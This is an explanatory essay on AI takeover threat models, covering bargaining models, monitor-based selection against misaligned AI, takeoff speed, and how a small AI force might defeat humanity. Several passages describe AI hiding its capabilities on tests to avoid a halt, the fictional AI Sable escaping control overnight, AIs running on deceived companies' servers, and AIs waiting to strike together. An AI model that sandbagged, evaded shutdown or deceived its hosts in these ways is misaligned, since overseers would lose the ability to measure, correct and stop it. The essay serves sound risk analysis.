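A peaceful agreement can still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) therefore compares what humans get from an agreement with what they had before AI. In its model, humans get a share *x* of all resources and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* now stands for how productive resources are when humans control them.

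Before AI, humans had all the resources at a productivity of 1. If AI raises productivity to *s*, humans with a share *x* of the resources are as well off as before when *sx* = 1, so they need a share of 1/*s*. At a productivity of 10, they need a tenth of the resources.

Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human help. An AI that does not care about people shares resources with them only to keep their help, so it gives up less than 1 − θ. A deal can benefit both sides only if

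θ < 1 − *m*.

Here *m* is the share humans need to match their position before AI, or the share that keeps their labour and infrastructure going, whichever is larger. The following table assumes that 1 per cent is enough to keep them working:

| Productivity AI keeps without humans | Upper limit on what it would give them | Can both gain at human productivity 3? | At 10? | At 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
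| 50% | 50% | yes | yes | yes |
| 80% | 20% | no | yes | yes |
| 95% | 5% | no | no | yes |
| 100% | nothing | no | no | no |

The condition does not depend on the AI's overall ability, because greater ability increases what the AI gains from human help and what it produces alone in the same proportion. Economic growth makes people easier to satisfy, as the table shows, but it gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy them once it can do everything without them.

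Humans may also not get a deal that benefits them, even when one is possible. Suppose their productivity is 10, they need 5 per cent of resources to keep working, and a breakdown in bargaining would cost them half of their former welfare. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them little more than 5 per cent, even if it could produce nothing without them, leaving their welfare at about 62 per cent of its level before AI. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of settings and found that the condition held in 62.3 per cent of them, but that an unaligned AI left humans better off in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the range of settings he chose and are not probabilities.

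Thompson expects comparative advantage to lead a superior AI to leave some work to people, because its own time has better uses. Mohseni accepts that this would make human help worth something, but points out that the help must be worth more than the share humans need. Horses and mules illustrate the danger, since their number in the United States fell by more than half once farmers and hauliers had tractors and motor vehicles.

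Competition among AI systems protects people in one of Thompson's cases, but in Mohseni's model it can raise the human share to no more than 1 − θ. Competition among humans lowers that share, because groups that can supply the same help undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the 5 per cent of people who control what the AI needs, such as computing hardware, stay better off than before AI until the AI could keep about 92 per cent of its productivity without them. Everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

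Humans would also have leverage if they could damage the AI. If the AI doesn't need their help, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output to secure their tenth of the resources. This gets harder as the AI's output grows. Destroying 50 units would halve the output of an AI that produces 100, but would cut the output of one that produces 10,000 by only 0.5%.

Once both kinds of leverage are gone, humans depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this as the weight the AI places on human welfare, where 0 is indifference and 1 is perfect alignment. Let κ be the AI's output per unit of resources. At a human productivity of 10, an AI with all the bargaining power must place a weight of more than κ/(κ + 3.7) on human welfare. This threshold is about 0.96 when κ is 100 and 0.996 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the required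 weight approaches 1 if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans.

The requirement is much weaker for an AI that can fully satisfy its goal. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that such an AI would have little reason to harm people who cared only about consumption. People who also wanted to be able to correct the AI would still need it to care about them, because correction could stop it from pursuing its goal.

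The basic model has no separate aligned AI systems working for humans. In Christiano's argument, such systems would help humans defend themselves, and their ability to inflict losses on a rival could grow along with the rival's output. So Mohseni's result does not refute the claim that alignment would protect humans if it required few extra resources, but it does show why trade is a poor substitute for alignment. This matters most if a misaligned system pulls ahead before the alignment work is done.

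### Keeping aligned AI from losing ground

Like Lo and Zhao, Mohseni examines whether AI would stay aligned while variants competed. Without penalties, misaligned variants multiply faster in his model because they leave nothing to humans. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if σ*q* is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to humans.

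Suppose that share is a tenth and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants. With a 15 per cent penalty, the average loss is 7.5 per cent, so misalignment is still an advantage. Raising the penalty to 40 per cent increases the average loss to 20 per cent, and misaligned variants die out.

If the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. With the 40 per cent penalty, misaligned variants still die out if they start as less than half of the population, but take over if they start as more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

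Having some well-aligned AI systems might not be enough to protect human welfare. If several care about it, each would prefer that another give up the resources to support it, and the systems that give less keep more and grow faster. In Mohseni's model, a single insufficiently aligned AI with resources of its own eventually reduces the human share until people are no better off than they were before AI.

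### Legal rights for AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to make trade more attractive to AI by changing the law. As Mohseni describes their argument, giving AI the right to make contracts and hold property would let humans and AI trade repeatedly, to the benefit of both. An AI that broke an agreement would risk losing the gains from later trades. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their argument because these "may simply not need anything from humans".

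Mohseni objects that these rights can keep the peace only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. The value of trade with humans falls towards zero as the AI stops needing them. Laws would then bind the AI only if something enforced them, and if the enforcer were another AI, humans would depend on that AI's alignment instead.

Barnett would answer that AI systems need the law to protect them from one another, so they would enforce it for their own sake. But they could protect one another's property and exclude humans, much as past societies protected their members' property while taking land from outsiders. The proposal also has a drawback for anyone worried about relative power, since AI systems that could own what they earned might lawfully overtake humans.

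### Why a growing AI cannot promise restraint

Two sides may fail to make a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states go to war. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 units. Each expects 40 units from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

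Humans and AI might still fight because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

To see how this could lead humans to attack, suppose they and an AI have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both years' units, minus a fifth that the war destroys. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning now, so they expect 0.9 × 160 = 144 units from fighting. Next year the AI will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. It could then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 of that year's units from a war and would accept no less, which leaves at most 28 for humans. Even if the AI gave humans all 100 units this year, they would get at most 128 in total, which is less than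 they expect from attacking now.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 150 units and the AI 50 to a war this year, from which the AI expects only 16. Under the deal, humans would take all 100 of this year's units and half of next year's. But next year the AI could expect 72 units from fighting, more than the 50 it had agreed to accept, so humans have no reason to believe its promise. If its chance of winning rose only from 10 to 20 per cent, humans could get up to 184 units in peace, and the two sides could reach a deal. With the other figures unchanged, peace fails if the AI's chance of winning next year exceeds 70 per cent.

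Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power explain several seemingly different conflicts. A declining state may attack before its rival grows stronger, and either side may attack because striking first gives it an advantage. States may also fight over something that would strengthen its owner in later disputes, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Powell describes another possible cause of war, in which permanently deterring an enemy costs more than trying to eliminate it.

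Learning more about an opponent does not always prevent war either. In Powell's example, Britain became more willing to fight before the Second World War as it grew surer that it could not accept what Hitler wanted.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the commitment problem to AI that has roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He expects AI's power to grow as developers use more data and computing hardware. Some abilities may appear abruptly, and AI may speed up its own improvement. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack early, and an AI that foresees the attack has a reason to strike first. Expecting a sudden shift in power can therefore lead to conflict before either side has a decisive advantage.

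Some disputes between humans and AI would be especially hard to settle because the settlement would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an off switch, which would weaken an AI that accepted it, and a right to self-improvement, which would make the AI stronger. He suggests capping increases in AI capabilities to keep power from shifting so quickly.

Goldstein thinks the two sides might struggle to limit a war if one began. Human enemies can often recognise shared stopping points, such as sparing cities or not crossing a coastline. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, which would make such limits harder to agree on.

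Goldstein's argument does not apply to AI that is far stronger than humanity, because a very powerful side loses little by fighting a very weak one. He compares this to people stepping on anthills. The commitment problem therefore matters most before a sudden shift, while humans can still resist.

The same problem could set human states against one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building superintelligent AI. Such a war could weaken or divide the human majority before humans faced any misaligned AI.

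Humans could also respond to an expected shift in power by halting AI development. In Mohseni's model, they do so when they expect a later agreement to leave them worse off than the present one. A halt can waste gains that both sides would have enjoyed if the AI could have committed to sharing them.

In one example, Mohseni varied how independent the AI would become and how much bargaining power it would gain. Wasteful halts occurred in 65 per cent of cases when the AI did not care about humans and in 86 per cent when it placed a weight of 0.8 on their welfare. They disappeared once the weight rose slightly above 0.995. Moderate alignment made wasteful halts more common because it improved the present agreement and gave humans more to lose by continuing.

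To halt development in time, humans also need to know how capable the AI has become. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whatever its goals. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable AI does so if hiding is not too burdensome, detection is unlikely enough and such systems are not too common. Humans then learn little about an AI's true ability from a poor test result. Hiding is also no evidence of misalignment, since an aligned AI that values continuing would do the same.

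Mohseni recommends that humans not base a decision to halt on capability alone, and that they find ways to bind AI to future terms while humans still have leverage. Any such arrangement would have to keep working even if the AI could later outthink the people or systems enforcing it.

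## How fast AI could gain on human power

A shift in power is sudden if it is over before humans can notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. Suddenness therefore depends on how long humans need to respond, as well as on how fast power shifts. A city that only has to move people uphill can respond to a flood with a week's warning, but two years' warning is too little for governments that need five to negotiate a treaty.

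Response times also vary. Operators can cut the power to a data centre within minutes of an order, so most of the delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. Aligned AI could shorten the delay by monitoring other systems, while an AI that hid its abilities would lengthen it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that regulators, laws and democratic procedures might lag behind rapidly improving AI. But people sometimes act early. The paper cites *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

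### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose one party has 1 per cent of all power and another has 99 per cent. The smaller party's power doubles *a* times a year and the larger party's doubles *b* times. To draw level, the smaller party must grow 99 times as much as the larger one, which takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6, extra doublings. It gains *a* − *b* of these each year, so it overtakes after

log₂(99) / (*a* − *b*) years.

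The growth rates in this table are invented for illustration:

| Smaller party doubles | Larger party doubles | Smaller party reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every year | every two years | 6.9 years | 13.3 years | 19.6 years |
| every six months | every year | 3.5 years | 6.6 years | 9.8 years |
| every month | every year | 3.8 months | 7.2 months | 10.7 months |

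Suppose people ignore the rival until it has a tenth of all power and then need a year to act. In the first row they still have more than six years before it overtakes them. In the last row they have three and a half months, so the shift is sudden by the definition above.

A party that started with 0.01 per cent of the total, rather than 1 per cent, would take only about twice as long, or 14 to 15 months in the last row. The difference in growth rates matters much more than the starting share, and the formula assumes that this difference lasts. A rival that doubled every month for three months and then ran out of electricity would still have less than a tenth of the total.

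### Where faster growth could come from

AI could improve the process that produces AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes three ways this could happen: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by one or more of these feedback loops. The software loop could be the fastest because it needs no new factories, and developers can use a better training method on existing chips soon after finding it.

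AI workers are also much easier to multiply than human ones. A surgeon takes decades to raise and train, but once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Even if models stopped improving, the number of copies the world could run would grow at that rate. More efficient software would increase the number further, since halving the computation each copy needs would allow twice as many to run. These copies would add to a misaligned AI's power only if it controlled the copies or the chips they ran on.

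A third source is automated industry. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI and robots could do all human mental and physical work. At present, a country that gets richer can't simply buy a larger population. With full automation, it could spend its output on more robot workers, which would produce more output to spend on robots. Forethought expects this to make growth accelerate, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after full automation.

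Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of a software intelligence explosion for Forethought in 2025. They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Their model starts once AI has fully automated AI research, and its results depend on how far software can improve before reaching its limits. Davidson estimated those limits by interviewing people about possible efficiency gains and having others review the results. He called the estimates especially speculative, and agreed with a critic that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulations.

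William MacAskill, a researcher at Forethought, gave a best guess of three to five years of progress happening in one year, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger explosion. Even three years of progress in one would be a serious problem for an institution that takes a year to react, because by the time it acted, its information would be as out of date as three-year-old information is now.

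Progress can be this fast without any jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about an earlier model of Davidson's, compares such progress to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down safely. In that model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

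### Whether one party could outgrow the rest

Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same shares of world output. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, however, the larger country pulls ahead. Forethought illustrates this with a formula for a country's output after *t* years,

Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*),

where Y₀ is the country's starting output and *k* sets the pace. If *k* is 0.001, a country with 60 units starts out growing by about 6 per cent a year and one with 40 units by about 4 per cent. The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 60 per cent to 69 per cent after ten years, 86 per cent after fifteen and 98 per cent after sixteen and a half. Its output would become infinite soon afterwards, so the formula can describe real growth only until physical limits slow it down.

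Growth of this kind would raise humans' share above 99 per cent as long as they remained the larger party, traded with one another and had AI as good as their rival's. It would work against them if the misaligned AI began accelerating first or already held more than half of the total.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If growth began accelerating in every country at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the American share above half, perhaps to 70 per cent, if the lead did for the United States what the industrial revolution did for Britain. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

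Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if a sudden cutoff reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of a smaller total and could recover quickly. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten a cutoff to get better terms.

Forethought finds it harder to answer the objection that countries behind the frontier can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods partly by adopting existing technology. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 was enough by itself to make similar systems easier to build. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by having their AI direct production abroad. If workers in a German factory followed an American AI's instructions, for example,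 the new robots would end up in Germany. To stop this, the United States would need a large, coordinated effort against the interests of its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made that effort, but is unsure whether any country would.

Members of a bloc that succeeded might worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a trading group and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to form the group, although a shared ideology or a strong government could hold it together.

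The company case is closer to that of a misaligned AI, which might begin inside a single laboratory. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up. To overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. At Forethought's estimated rate of one doubling a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought calls this route unlikely but "strikingly plausible". According to a later note, a software intelligence explosion could make the necessary speed easier to reach.

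A company could keep its discoveries secret more easily than a country could. One reader of the analysis argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI did the research, because few humans would know the secrets and no human spy could join a team of AI systems. This would keep the discoveries from reaching rivals, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice if the AI researchers were misaligned.

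### What a lead is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He drew on military history since the industrial revolution. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete ten years later, and he thought Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If a lead of about 30 years was once enough to beat everyone else, and AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads of about that length.

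Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). A lead of a given length is worth more when progress is faster, but leads don't usually stay the same length when progress speeds up. Suppose the leading project has 200 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, which puts the rival two years behind. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rival needs only about ten weeks to discover those 200 ideas. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 2,000 secrets.

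How much the lead shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, the lead in time stays the same, as it would between identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second is still three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does, and its lead in time shrinks a lot.

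Kokotajlo accepted that this overturned his main argument. He still thought that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. He also thought it would probably be enough for one company to be doing about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A software intelligence explosion inside one laboratory would concentrate research in this way, so the correction weakens his argument most when the takeoff is spread across many projects.

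Christiano expected such a spread partly because he thought AI progress came mostly from computing hardware, energy, data and other software, and less from a few brilliant people's insights. A project that kept everything to itself would need to buy these things from the rest of the economy, and would fall behind projects that sold their technology to pay for them. It would also lose the chance to trade for other companies' private innovations. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could fund a secret project by taxing the booming economy. Christiano agreed that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted only that something as small as a company could do it.

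Robin Hanson took a similar view in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expected AI to improve through many modest innovations made in different places, because most technologies have developed that way. A single team would then rarely produce more than everyone else combined, and teams that specialised and traded would do better than one that tried to build everything itself.

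These are good reasons to expect many capable AI systems, but they don't ensure that humans stay in charge of them. A misaligned system at a leading laboratory starts with whatever lead the laboratory has. Kokotajlo also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, already controlled by its AI, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. The gains from trade could also go mainly to a few companies. One participant in the discussion of his argument imagined a boom that left a single board member at an AI company with more control over the future than any company director has today.

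### The dispute over a sudden jump

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI with methods like today's will cause human extinction. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, whose developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. In that time it works out how to escape their control, and it eventually defeats humanity.

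The writer Clara Collier objected in her review *More Was Possible* that the book's argument depended on a rapid leap from subhuman to superhuman AI, which the book barely defended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier answered that if AI improves continuously, people can learn from mistakes with weaker systems first. She noted that Yudkowsky had once predicted AI would take almost no time to go from the abilities of a village idiot to those of Einstein, but real systems have spent years in that range. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think his arguments depended on fast takeoff.

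*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal named after the book's initials, agrees with Yudkowsky. It notes that Sable can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity, and that the book allows for thousands of AI systems that all wait for the right day to attack. It also objects to equating "continuous" with "slow". It argues that there is only one try because failure would be irreversible, however similar the dangerous system is to earlier ones. It compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers may have launched plenty of spacecraft before, but if the one mission fails, they can't use what they learn from it.

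In her reply, Clara Collier accepted that her description of the leap had been too extreme and defended a narrower claim. The book says that nothing anyone plans to do could work. She thought this certainty required the first dangerous AI to be radically different from earlier systems, because otherwise what people learned from those systems might help. She agreed that the chance of disaster was unacceptably high, but she doubted that every superintelligent AI could take over the world, since tasks such as biological engineering may need slow experiments however intelligent the planner is. There could be a wide range of AIs that surpass human experts but still cannot defeat everybody.

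They also disagreed about whether Sable was a leap from earlier models. Collier pointed to the new abilities and plans it develops in a single night. Another commenter answered that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and Sable was just the first one smart enough to make a plan work. He attributed the change to three technical advances of a kind that often arrive together in a new generation of models.

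AI ability could grow smoothly while control of the world changed hands abruptly, just as a prisoner who digs a foot of tunnel every day escapes on one particular night. The sudden edge in premise 4 therefore does not require a sudden jump in ability. Collier's point still matters for how likely an abrupt change of control is, because guards who have months to find the tunnel have a better chance than guards who have an hour, provided that they search and know what they are looking for.

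### What the measurements show

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of AI ability. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A later analysis, from September 2026, found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on this measure therefore sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since, which is some evidence against an explosion in AI ability already being under way, although the index's points have no fixed meaning outside the tests.

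METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This makes an acceleration harder to measure in the most capable systems, where it would matter most.

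The laboratories publish figures about their own research. Cunningham and colleagues report several:

- In a test of AI research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
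- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Anthropic added in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. These figures all point in the same direction, but none directly measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. More code isn't necessarily more progress, and OpenAI's figure measures how the company uses its computing, not the results. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

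Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or computing hardware. Their main measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training computation. They estimate that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, and that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

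To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. That fourfold gain works out to compound growth of about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

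The result is sensitive to its inputs. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, puts the growth at tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. With that figure alone changed, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the estimated 9 per cent exceeds. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high. If workers became only twice as productive, each point would add about 4 per cent. The average over the period may also hide a recent rise, since each new point could add more than the last.

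Some obstacles might stop an acceleration after it has begun. AI may be much better at improving some parts of AI research than others. If two stages each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the other stage. Some improvements also work only at large scale. In a 2025 study discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of the first stage of training had grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that pattern holds, better algorithms will help less than expected until companies build more hardware.

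AI progress can be fast even if it fails the 15 per cent test, because the test holds hardware and human labour fixed. Companies keep adding both, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more. AI ability has grown quickly for years without passing the test. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines better hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Skilled forecasters without the experts' background put it at 8 per cent.

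### Ability and power grow at different rates

METR's doubling time doesn't fit the formula for shares, because it measures the length of the tasks AI can complete and the formula is about power. Being able to complete a task twice as long does not give an AI twice as much property, control of twice as many machines or twice as much say over anyone's decisions. Nobody has a comparable measure of how fast AI's power is growing.

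Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow abilities, which help with AI research itself, and broad abilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities help especially where a computer can check the result quickly, as it can with code. The feedback loop needs only narrow abilities, so AI could rapidly get better at designing AI while hospitals and building sites changed little. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though it could become broad if, for example, the AI discovered how to learn new tasks from very little data.

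So far, AI's economic effects have lagged well behind its abilities. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Most ways of turning ability into power require customers, factories, permits and other people's consent, which take time to get. This delay gives humans longer to respond, but only if the AI gains power in those ways. An AI that could take control of existing machines would not need the nine monthly doublings that Forethought's company needed to build its own.

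## Whether a small AI force could defeat a much larger human one

In an open fight, a small force needs far more effective fighters to beat a large one. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, showed why in 1916 with a simple model in which every fighter can fire at every enemy. The outnumbered side takes more fire and loses a larger fraction of its firepower with each casualty, so a force's strength grows with the square of its size. A side outnumbered 99 to 1 needs fighters about 9,800 (99 × 99) times as effective as the enemy's. If it can fight the larger side as 99 equal groups, one after another, its fighters need to be only 99 times as effective.

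The smaller side can also grow before it fights, recruit part of the larger side, or attack before the other side knows there is a war. Most arguments that a small AI force could win depend on one of these rather than on an open battle.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that AIs no more capable than humans could defeat humanity, because they would not remain a small force for long. He set aside why they might attack and supposed that AIs with human-like skill in research and planning were working together to defeat humanity.

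His estimate relies on training an AI taking far more computation than running it. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The hardware used for training could therefore run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age, and over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, so Karnofsky thought their population could quickly reach billions.

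He based these figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, the same hardware could run only 3 million copies for a year.

One reader checked the estimate by comparing the computation needed to train a language model with the computation needed to run it. A developer can use about as much computation as training took to have the model write roughly as much text as it was trained on. For a model trained on much of the internet, that is an enormous amount of work. The reader came to largely agree with Karnofsky, but expected the number of copies to level off once developers ran short of new training text, even as each copy became more capable.

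The AIs in this argument might own almost nothing. Their strength would come from the work they do on hardware owned by people who believe the AIs are working for them. Humans could therefore hold 99 per cent of the world's wealth and still face an opponent with more workers than they had.

### Bodies, servers and warning signs

Karnofsky responded on Cold Takes to the objection that AIs have no bodies. He argued that they could persuade or pay people to help them, and could operate robots and military equipment remotely. He compared them to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours, who wanted to bring down our civilisation and could reach it only through the internet. He thought we would be right to worry about such a population.

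People could also switch off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property that human allies owned for them or inside a company they had deceived about what its machines were doing. If such a base became dangerous enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they already do with many small countries.

AIs that killed everyone would have to keep themselves running. One reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that they would need robots to operate power stations, drive lorries and build more robots. The reader thought they would need at least many thousands of humanoid robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Another reader replied that the AIs could manage for decades on existing chips and salvaged parts. The need for robots is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon kill everyone and survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could take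 control and keep people working. This need will matter less as companies build more robots.

Karnofsky expected some warning signs but wasn't confident that people could act on them in time. In revolutions and civil wars, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see that enough others will join them. AIs that expected to fail alone might likewise behave well until they could act together. Strictly limiting the number of AIs wouldn't remove the danger. Cold Takes quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because one escaped AI could rent hardware and multiply with little competition.

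Other readers thought that waiting would be harder than this suggests. Slave revolts have usually failed, and slave owners who know a revolt is possible take precautions. Waiting also gives developers time to build newer AIs, which may have different goals and defeat the older one. The older AI therefore has a reason to act early, while it is weaker and people have a better chance of stopping it. If many AI projects are competing, clumsy attempts might come before a competent one.

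### The first-strike objection

Some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption imagined a duel between two equally fast cowboys, one of whom plans to copy whatever the other does. The copier loses because his opponent shoots him before he can learn that the winning strategy is to shoot first.

The losing cowboy could have shot first, so he had an equally good strategy available, which is all that strategy-stealing requires. But he knew he was in a duel, whereas humans can't strike first against a misaligned AI they haven't discovered.

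Even an equal chance of striking first would not be much comfort. Suppose there are a hundred groups, 99 human and one AI, and each has a weapon that destroys all the others. If each group is equally likely to fire first, humans have a 99 per cent chance of winning, in line with Taylor's theorem, but only the winning group survives. If only the AI is willing to fire, humans end up with nothing.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano lists possible failures that cover parts of this problem, such as human fragility and recklessness. The critic thought the essay should have begun with the possibility of a surprise attack, since such an attack could let a side with 1 per cent of resources end up with everything.

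Humans can prepare for a surprise attack without knowing who will launch it. Nuclear powers keep submarines hidden at sea so that no first strike can destroy all their weapons. This deters other states because they have cities and armies to lose, but an AI with copies hidden on rented machines in many countries would be harder to punish. Protective masks, food stores and equipment that works without the internet would help the defenders no matter who attacked.

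### What stopping a minority requires

Christiano himself replies that a majority can simply stop a dangerous minority. People respond to arson, for example, by calling the fire brigade and the police rather than by burning down the arsonist's house.

To defeat the AI, people must detect the threat, work out which system is responsible, agree on a response and carry it out before the AI succeeds. The owner of a data centre can switch it off without anyone else's agreement, but agreement is much harder to reach if the AI is running in twenty countries or making a lot of money for its hosts.

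A weakness at any stage can make the response fail. If detection, agreement and timely action each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, people would stop the AI only 51 per cent of the time. They might also have to stop many attempts. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping a hundred in a row, although defenders could improve those odds by learning from early failures.

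Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered in a 2022 essay what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AI. In his scenario, careful developers already have powerful AI under their control, but careless ones might still release something dangerous. He doubted that the careful developers' AI would be enough to protect everyone. An out-of-control AI could break laws and wreck things that people depend on, while the defenders' AI would have to obey the law and wait for people to trust its advice. Destruction can also be easier than protection. Byrnes thought an adequate defence might require measures far more drastic or intrusive than most societies would now accept.

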